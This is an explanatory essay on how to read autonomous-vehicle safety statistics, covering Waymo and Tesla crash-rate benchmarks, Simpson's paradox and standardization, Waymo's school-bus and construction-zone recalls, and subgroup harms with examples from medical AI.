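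Jang estimated the effect of empty cars for all operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and in 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with people aboard, the share was 44%, so the empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That figure applies only to how often a crash hurts someone, not to how often the cars crash, so it can't be used to discount Waymo's safety advantage by 42%. Jang also cautions that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

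Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82% below the benchmark. This is strong evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the result. Whether to correct for empty cars depends on who is asking. A passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied car, while a city can fairly count having nobody inside to injure as a benefit, provided it also counts the traffic that empty cars add.

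### Which human to compare with

The human average in these benchmarks includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crashes change when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the cars drive as well as a person should. Teoh and colleagues call both questions legitimate and warn that "simply having lower crash rates than humans does not mean" that a deployment is safe.

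Britain set the higher standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which calls for safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Being safer than drunk drivers is not enough to meet that standard. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. When Waymo tests how well its cars avoid collisions, it compares them with a model of such a driver, but it says the lack of mileage data makes it hard to turn the model into a crash rate. Still, to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer than the average driver, even though other people would still run into them.

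The types of crash also suggest careful driving. IIHS judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended someone twice, compared with about 22 times expected at the human rate. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, though that difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars don't avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that they get hit instead.

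On crash rates, Waymo probably meets the British careful-driver standard on the streets it uses. But the standard also applies to conduct in particular situations. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, is examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. This is one of roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's data. Under the standard, it matters whether a careful driver would have been going slower near a school, and the crash rate can't be used to determine that.

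Newer cars are another possible benchmark, since they have better safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall population and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the comparison cars made little difference. Claims are useful evidence because they don't depend on a company's description of its own crash, although Waymo took part in the study.

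For trips that would otherwise go to Uber, the best comparison is with Uber drivers, but the data are poor. Cruise claimed its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using a benchmark equivalent to 65 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated an Uber rate of only 15.5 from the company's 2020 reports to the state. They put the rate for Cruise's driverless cars at 59 to 64, about four times Uber's.

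Both comparisons are imperfect because Uber drivers may not report every scrape. Waymo's rate in the same study was 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly lower than Uber's, but it was based on only 14 crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 24, so the study could not show whether Waymo or Uber was safer.

### The 40% reduction that failed

In January 2017, NHTSA reported that the rate of Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, a feature that helps with steering. Elon Musk tweeted the result, and according to The Drive, Tesla repeatedly used it to defend itself.

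Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems, a Maryland company, asked for the underlying data. NHTSA refused, Whitfield sued, and the agency released the data in November 2018. Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) then reported that the data did not support the claim. The main fault was in the mileage data. According to Autocar's account of the reanalysis, the agency studied 43,781 cars but used mileage for only 14,791 of them, which inflated the crash rate before Autosteer.

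Missing mileage data can make a feature seem safer than it is. If a feature has no effect, but an analyst counts every crash before its installation and only 60% of the miles, the "before" crash rate comes out 1.67 times too high and the feature appears to reduce crashes by 40%. Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot's Steering Feature* (2019) reports that NHTSA said it was reviewing the findings "with interest". The reanalysis shows that the agency's data could not support its figure, but it does not prove that Autosteer was useless or dangerous.

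The false number came from a public regulator that sold no cars, so independence was not enough to prevent the error. Outsiders found the error once they had the data. They already have a list of Waymo's crashes and its miles in each area, though the company counts the miles itself. Waymo would have to be overstating its miles by a factor of 5.6 for its injury crash rate to equal the human benchmark. By the company's figures, its cars average at least 1,000 miles a week. With an error that large, the true average could be as low as 26 miles a day, which is implausibly little for a taxi.

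## Splitting the number: Simpson's paradox

Even with accurate crash counts and mileage, a rate ratio can mislead if one side did more of its driving on easy roads. In the extreme case, a system has a lower crash rate than people over all its miles but a higher one on every type of road. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the result for the pooled data is reversed in every stratum, or part into which the data are split. The British statistician Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951. Charpentier (2025) writes in *When Numbers Mislead Us* that Simpson did not consider it a paradox and that the name dates from the 1970s.

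### How an average reverses

An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata:

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *r*₁ is the rate in the first stratum and *w*₁ is the share of exposure that falls in it, so the weights add up to 1. Two groups can have different overall rates because their *r*'s differ, their *w*'s differ, or both. Only the *r*'s measure how well each group does under the same conditions.

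The standard medical example comes from Charig and colleagues (1986), who compared treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, while percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83%. But open surgery had the higher success rate for both small and large stones.

| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
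| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the puncture patients. The overall rate for surgery is therefore 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%, close to its rate for large stones. The puncture's overall rate is close to its rate for small stones.

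Standardization removes this effect by giving both treatments the same mix of stone sizes. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, surgery would have succeeded in 83% of cases and the puncture in 78%, the reverse of the headline figures. This still doesn't prove that surgery was better. The operations dated from 1972 to 1980 and the punctures from 1980 to 1985, and the patients or their care may have changed in other ways.

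The same can happen with cars. In this invented example, the system crashes 20% more often than human drivers on both highways and city streets.

| | Human miles | Human crashes per million miles | System's miles | System's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 30% | 1.0 | 90% | 1.2 |
| City streets | 70% | 4.0 | 10% | 4.8 |
| Overall | 100% | 3.1 | 100% | 1.56 |

A company could truthfully advertise half as many crashes per mile as human drivers. But people who did 90% of their driving on highways would have a rate of only 1.3, and the company's rate of 1.56 is 20% higher.

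If a system is worse than people in every stratum, its overall rate can't be lower than the human rate in the safest stratum, however it divides its miles. In this example, the safest human rate is 1.0 and the system's overall rate is 1.56, so a full reversal is possible. A system with an overall rate of 0.9 would have to be safer than people in at least one stratum, which rules out a full reversal.

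### Waymo's figure, city by city

Waymo passes this test in the IIHS data. Its overall rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, and the lowest human rate in any of the four cities is 2.40. A difference in the mix of cities could still have exaggerated the 68% reduction, so standardizing is worthwhile. The table uses the crash counts and mileages that Teoh and colleagues give for each city, again counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

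| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 131 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 38 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 21 | 6 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Total | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 192 | 64 |

The expected crashes are Waymo's miles in each city multiplied by the human crash rate there. Human drivers covering the same miles in each city would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, which is almost the same as the headline figure.

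This was true even though the mixes differed. Los Angeles had 41% of the human miles and 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco had 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. People crash least often in San Francisco, so giving it Waymo's larger share lowers the human benchmark. But Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix, where the human rate is highest, which offsets part of the effect. With Waymo's mix of cities, the human rate falls only from 4.06 to 3.84.

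One can also split the data by year, since Waymo did 80% of its driving in 2024. Matching both city and year raises the expected number to about 206 and the reduction to 69%. That small gain is doubtful because it depends on a sharp drop in the official estimate of human mileage in Phoenix in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect the drop may be a data error.

Austin is an apparent exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% above the human one, but this is almost no evidence that the cars drive worse there. Waymo had 2 crashes in Austin, against 1.9 expected at the human rate. One fewer would have turned the 3% excess into a reduction of about 48%. Even if the cars were as good in Austin as elsewhere, there would be about a one in seven chance of two or more crashes over that distance. Anyone who splits the data into enough pieces will find some results like this.

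Speed limit could matter as well as city and year. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo may keep to slow streets, which might be safer. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit, so one can't standardize for it directly. But to explain the whole advantage, people on Waymo's streets would have to crash only a third as often as people in the same cities generally. In Waymo's location-weighted benchmarks, people instead have more injury crashes where its cars drive.

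### Using the figure to predict results elsewhere

Suppose Waymo had driven 80% of its miles in San Francisco and 20% in Phoenix, with the same crash rates in each city as before:

- Waymo: 0.8 × 1.56 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 1.47 crashes per million miles
- Humans: 0.8 × 2.40 + 0.2 × 4.63 = 2.85 crashes per million miles

The reduction falls from 67% to 48%, though nothing has changed in either city. A journalist comparing two annual reports might conclude that the cars had got worse.

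This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for San Francisco, where the IIHS data probably understate Waymo's advantage. In Waymo's own injury data, moving miles to San Francisco would raise the headline figure.

The 68% reduction therefore depends on the particular mix of cities. To predict the result in a new city, one has to decide what will carry over. If the percentage carries over, then in a city where human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles, Waymo would have 0.96. If Waymo's own crash rate carries over, it would have 1.28, a reduction of 57%. The four cities give some support to the second method, because without Austin, Waymo's rate ranges only from 1.10 to 1.56, while the human rate ranges from 2.40 to 4.63. But three cities are too few to show which method is right, so a careful forecast would give both answers.

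Neither method works for conditions the cars haven't driven in. Standardization reweights measured rates, and these data contain no driverless Waymo crashes or miles on freeways. Teoh and colleagues say that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. To judge safety on snowy roads, a state needs data from snowy roads, or at least a good reason to think that snow makes little difference.

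### Tesla and the easy miles

Mileage mix matters much more for driver-assistance systems because the driver decides when to switch them on. Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018 for its cars with and without Autopilot, which at the time was meant mainly for freeways. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) compared the Autopilot rates with those of manually driven Teslas using safety features such as automatic emergency braking. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average.

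Tesla did not publish the miles by type of road, so Goodall took the split from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers drove 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, but only 30% of their other miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. Goodall took the difference in crash risk from a much larger study, which recorded about 3,500 drivers in their own cars. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

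For the first quarter of 2021, the calculation goes as follows. Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If *F* is the freeway rate, then

0.93 × *F* + 0.07 × 2.01 × *F* = 23.9

which gives *F* = 22.3 and a rate of 44.9 off freeways. With the national mix of 28% freeway miles, the overall Autopilot rate becomes 38.6. The same steps barely change the rate without Autopilot, which goes from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles already had a mix close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters the average falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot comes out worse.

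The 10% is uncertain because it depends on the factor of 2.01. Goodall had to assume that this factor applied to Teslas and that the study's crashes were about as severe as Tesla's. In Tesla's figures for 2025, cars driven without the assistance switched on had 3.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile off highways as on them. With that factor, Autopilot's 43% advantage would become a crash rate about a third higher than that of manual driving. But in the study of 3,500 drivers, airbag crashes were about equally common on and off freeways, which would leave the 43% intact, though the study had only about nine such crashes. Goodall's reanalysis is good evidence that the 43% was unreliable, but it is only weak evidence of how safe Autopilot was.

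Tesla has since improved its reporting by separating highway miles from other miles for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets but still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of studies supporting its application for approval in Europe, gives separate figures for four types of road. The table shows major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, in North America from January to October 2025. It again compares FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features.

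| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Overall | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% |

At the manual rates for each type of road, FSD's miles would have produced about 752 major collisions, but there were 382. Matching the mix of roads reduces FSD's advantage from 61% to 49%. FSD still has the lower rate on every type of road, so there is no reversal.

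The remaining 49% may still reflect easier driving. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates. Goodall notes that drivers often switched Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier moments on the same road. Because a person supervises FSD, even a perfectly adjusted figure would measure the safety of the car and the driver together.

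Tesla's best-known claims use the average American driver as the comparison, which is weaker. *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that Tesla claimed seven times fewer collisions overall but five times fewer off highways. The national databases Tesla uses do not split crashes by road type in a comparable way, so Tesla estimates the split by assuming that other drivers' crash rates vary between highways and other roads as they do for people driving Teslas.

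In the 2025 data, for example, the manual rate on highways was 0.42 times the overall manual rate, and the rate elsewhere was 1.49 times the overall rate. Tesla puts the US average at about 1.5 major collisions per million miles, so the method would assign American drivers a rate of about 0.64 on highways and 2.26 elsewhere. These rates average back to 1.5 only if Americans do 46% of their driving on highways, as Tesla owners did. If the national share were a third, the rates would average 1.7, and the benchmark would be about 13% too high. Tesla derived both the "five times" and the "seven times" from the same national total, so the first is not an independent check on the second.

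### What the 2026 Tesla data can show

In February 2026 Tesla published new totals for North America. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles, and more than 16,000 in about 35 billion manual miles with active safety features. The rate per mile is about 59% lower with FSD, but this figure again combines all types of road. If the mix of roads was similar to that in 2025, the reduction on the same types of road would be closer to half.

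Changes in where drivers use FSD complicate comparisons over time. The overall rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025, but this understates the improvement because drivers were also using it more in cities. With the 2024 mix of driving, the rate would have fallen by 26%.

Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the trend has since reversed. By the post's tally of Tesla's reports, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. If crash rates on and off highways had stayed at their 2025 levels, that shift alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%, so only a larger increase would suggest that FSD was driving worse.

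The post also tallies crashes with airbag deployments from NHTSA's reports for January to September 2026. There were 414 off highways, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. These are counts, and FSD mileage also grew quickly. If crash rates had stayed the same on both kinds of road, the shift toward city driving should have raised the ratio of off-highway to highway crashes by about 29%. The ratio rose by only 10%, so the counts don't show that city driving in particular got worse.

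The sources also don't match. Highways account for 56% of the crashes in the NHTSA tally but only 37% of FSD's major collisions in Tesla's 2025 data. The post labels its chart as Tesla driver assistance, so the chart may include Autopilot, which people use mostly on freeways. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within 5 seconds before impact, while NHTSA collects reports if it was on within 30 seconds. Dividing NHTSA's crashes by Tesla's FSD miles would therefore combine mismatched numbers.

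Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to require companies to report their mileage, the type of road and the operating conditions. The agency says it has not adjusted its crash data for miles driven. With the information the senators want, outsiders could run roughly the same analysis for Tesla that IIHS's data allow for Waymo.

Tesla's European figures show why it is useful to split collision data by road type. EVwire (2026) reports that from April to July 2026, FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles in five countries, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, we would expect 8.6 collisions in FSD's miles, and chance alone would produce zero less than once in 5,000 times. Because these figures cover only highways, the mix of highways and city streets can't explain the gap, but drivers' choice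 of when to use FSD on the highway still could.

### When splitting gives the wrong answer

A finer split isn't always better. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, explains in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014) that one can't tell from the numbers alone whether to split them, because the answer depends on what caused what. In its simplest form, his rule is to adjust for common causes of the treatment and the outcome, but not for consequences of the treatment.

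Stone size is a common cause. It influenced both which treatment a patient got and whether the treatment worked, so one should compare patients with stones of the same size. City and road type usually play this role for cars, because a company or driver chooses where to use the system and the place affects the risk of a crash.

Suppose the numbers in the kidney-stone table came instead from a trial that randomly assigned 700 patients to two drugs, and the rows showed blood pressure after treatment, with low pressure in the top row. The second drug brought 270 of its 350 patients into the low group, and the first only 87. The first drug does better in both rows, as surgery did. But lowering blood pressure is how the second drug helps, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same pressure would hide that benefit. The pooled figures, 83% for the second drug and 78% for the first, are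 now the right ones to use, so a patient should take the second drug.

Speeding is a similar case on the road. Suppose people drive half their miles above the speed limit, with 6 crashes per million miles, and half within it, with 2. Their overall rate is 4. A robotaxi on the same streets is 10% worse in each category, with rates of 6.6 and 2.2, but it speeds for only 2% of its miles, so its overall rate is 2.29. As in the earlier highway example, the system is worse in every category but better overall. Here, though, the pooled figure is the right one, because driving within the limit is part of what the robotaxi does, and it prevents 43% of crashes. An analyst who controlled for speed would wrongly conclude that the robotaxi was more dangerous.

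Some variables can be a common cause or a consequence, depending on the decision. Road type is a common cause if people switch FSD on because they are already on a highway. But if having FSD led them to choose a highway over a shorter route through town, road type would partly be a consequence, and splitting by it would remove a real benefit from the comparison. Comparing all the driving of people who have FSD with all the driving of similar people who don't would include that benefit.

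In the best-known example from outside medicine, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973. In the data for six departments that Charpentier reproduces, women had the higher admission rate in four, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Splitting by department is right if the question is whether departments favored men among their own applicants. It can't show whether unfairness had earlier steered women away from the departments that were easier to enter, because their choice of department would be a consequence of that unfairness.

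The pooled figure is also the one to use if both sides had the same mix, as in a large randomized trial, or if one only wants the total. Charpentier cites a comparison in which Sweden had a higher death rate than Costa Rica, 9.29 against 8.12 per thousand, because it had more old people, although Swedes of every age were less likely to die. Someone choosing the healthier country should compare people of the same age, but an official planning cemeteries should use the overall rate. A hospital estimating how many robotaxi crashes to prepare for next year also needs the fleet's total, provided the cars will drive the same mix of streets.

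## Looking for people and situations that fare worse

Even when Simpson's paradox plays no part and the overall improvement is real, some people can be worse off than before.

Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year in a city, including 50 wheelchair users. Robotaxis then replace all the human drivers, and injuries fall to 200 a year.

| | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with robotaxis | Change |
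|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 50 | 100 | +100% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 100 | −89% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | −80% |

The company could truthfully advertise 80% fewer injuries, even though its cars would injure twice as many wheelchair users as human drivers did. Wheelchair users would go from 5% of the injured to 50%.

The headline figure does limit how badly a group can fare. Let *s* be the group's share of injuries under human driving, *g* its own rate ratio and *o* the rate ratio for everyone else. Then

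overall rate ratio = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *o*

A low overall ratio rules out harm to large groups but still allows substantial harm to small ones. Since *o* can't be negative, *g* can't exceed the overall ratio divided by *s*. Waymo's overall ratio for injury crashes is 0.18, so a group with 5% of the benchmark's injury crashes could have at most 3.6 times as many as before. A group with more than 18% of them must have fewer than before.

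A group can also gain less from a deployment than others do. That may be unfair, but it is a weaker reason to stop the deployment than harm to the group would be, because stopping it would leave the group worse off too.

### Uneven gains on the road

Waymo's reported safety gains vary widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of the benchmark's. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over whether it is hit from behind.

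Both figures are improvements, and no crash type that Waymo lists has a higher count than its benchmark. The weakest result is for head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo had 9 of these against a benchmark of 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues found 3 police-reportable crashes with cyclists in Waymo's 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. The rate ratio is 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be 62% lower than the human one or nearly four times as high. This result doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are. The researchers add that the companies' reports probably include very minor cyclist incidents that police databases miss, which would push the ratio up.

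Waymo's own comparison covers over five times the distance and shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65, a reduction of 86%. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 74% to 94%. But this result depends more on the choice of benchmark than the headline figure does. Waymo's benchmark implies 0.24 cyclist crashes per million miles, nearly five times the human rate in the IIHS data, while its benchmark for all injury crashes is 2.5 times the IIHS rate.

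The gap may be larger because people cycle most in the dense districts where Waymo does much of its driving. But at the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had only about 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's miles, and 9 is not clearly better than 14. Waymo's cars are probably safer for cyclists, but the 86% figure is less certain than the 82% for everyone.

Automated cars may also do worse in some situations. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang, the automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven vehicles to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely to crash during turns.

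The odds ratio of 5.25 is weak evidence about robotaxis. The study compared crashes only with other crashes and had no mileage data, so it can't separate bad driving at dusk from simply driving more at that hour. If a fleet did 18% of its driving at dawn and dusk and people did 4% of theirs then, the odds ratio would be about 5.3 even if the fleet drove equally well at all hours. The study also pooled driverless cars with cars using driver-assistance systems.

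The IIHS study can't settle the matter because it groups dawn and dusk with daylight. Mileage broken down by hour could settle it, but only the companies have that data. Until they publish it, the finding is a good reason to ask about dusk, but it is too weak to justify keeping the cars off the road then.

### Hazards that crash counts miss

All these figures leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. The clearest example is passing a stopped school bus, since US traffic law requires other drivers to stop to protect children getting on and off. Media reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped buses led the federal regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

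Waymo traced the fault to a software update that reached most of its fleet in mid-September, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, and afterward it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and formally recalled them in December.

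The feature existed before the software release that introduced the fault, so miles driven on earlier software were no evidence about the fault. The fault affected every car with that release, but it would not have shown up in the crash rate.

Cars kept passing buses after the fix, at least one of them for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

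In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total count is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

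Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and up to a year has passed since the fix. Assuming a full year, if 60 of every 100 incidents came afterward, the monthly number fell from 20 to about 5. If 95 did, it rose from 2.5 to about 8. Growth in the fleet and summer school closures also affect the comparison. The fix clearly didn't end the problem, but without the count and the dates, nobody outside the agency and the company can tell whether it helped.

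Road workers face a similar hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began to resume freeway service on June 25. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the danger as a car that enters a closed zone and continues "driving at speed."

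This fix did not end the problem either. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more such incidents between October 1 and November 6. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the latest entries, on Highway 101, had caused no injuries or collisions. On November 19 it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

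These incidents do not outweigh the average benefit. Even if each of the 13 entries in April and May had a one in ten chance of causing a serious crash, which is surely too high, the expected harm would be 1.3 serious crashes. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevented four or five in the same 37 days. But most of the benefit went to people on city streets, while the workers standing behind cones, who were few, faced the danger. Waymo's headline comparison also leaves out freeways, so it does not measure the risk to those workers.

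Firefighters have a different complaint, about cars that stop. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 74 cases in which the San Francisco Fire Department reported interference from robotaxis, though nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person. Eleven of them (15%) were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that the paper acknowledges is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls. That call volume could explain the district's share of the cases. If it accounts for 15% of the city's calls, robotaxis interfered there no more often per call than elsewhere, though its residents would still have borne more of the delays.

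### Patients whom the average hides

Medical researchers have studied this problem longer and have shown that the group at risk may be one that nobody thought to record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*. One of their examples is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

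The model's overall AUC was 0.87. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and for them the AUC was 0.94. For patients without a drain it was 0.77. The model had probably learned, in part, to recognize the tube. Patients whose doctors had already found the problem therefore raised its average, and it did worse for those who still needed a diagnosis. The dataset had no label for drains, so the researchers had to go back to the images and add one.

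For groups that hospitals do record, the usual concern is missed disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models labeled a sick patient as having no finding (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, 2021). In the collection that recorded race and insurance, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Rates were even higher for some combinations, such as Hispanic women.

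Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that such gaps can come partly from the data. Software extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and it may make more errors for some groups than others. The groups also differ in how common and how severe each disease is. Their criticism makes the cause of the gap uncertain, but it doesn't show that the models were safe for the patients they missed.

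The study also didn't compare the model's results in each group with what those patients' doctors would have done, which matters more for deployment than how the groups compare with one another. If a model misses 20% of disease cases in one group and 30% in another, the second group is still better off with the model if doctors would miss 35% of its cases, but worse off if they would miss only 25%.

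Yang and colleagues compared newer models with doctors in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025). The models matched radiologists on average for some diseases, but they underdiagnosed marginalized groups more than board-certified radiologists did. The gaps were largest in combined groups such as Black women. The radiologists read the X-rays for a study, without the patient's history, so the comparison doesn't fully reflect hospital practice. Still, it is better evidence than a gap between groups alone that some patients would fare worse with AI.

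Language models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can change the patient's description and nothing else. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models many versions of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing only details such as race, income or housing. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and more often recommended advanced scans for those described as rich. Illness can't explain these differences because it was the same in every version of a case. The experiment didn't measure how many patients are harmed, which depends on whether doctors follow the advice.

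### Losers who exist only by chance

Some groups seem to fare worse only by chance, which is probably why Waymo's crash rate looked high in Austin. The standard example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. Yet when the investigators divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra.

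| | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| Other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |
| All patients | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra and very good for everyone else. The investigators published this to show how unreliable such results are. A doctor who acted on it would have withheld a life-saving drug from about a sixth of patients.

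Comparing many groups makes false alarms likely. If a system works equally well for everyone and an analyst tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look different. Small groups produce the most extreme results because chance affects them most.

One remedy is to name the groups in advance, with a reason for each. For robotaxis, the list might include cyclists, children near schools, wheelchair users, road workers and emergency crews. These people look or move differently from most road users, or work where the normal rules don't apply. A difference found in a listed group deserves much more weight than one found by searching.

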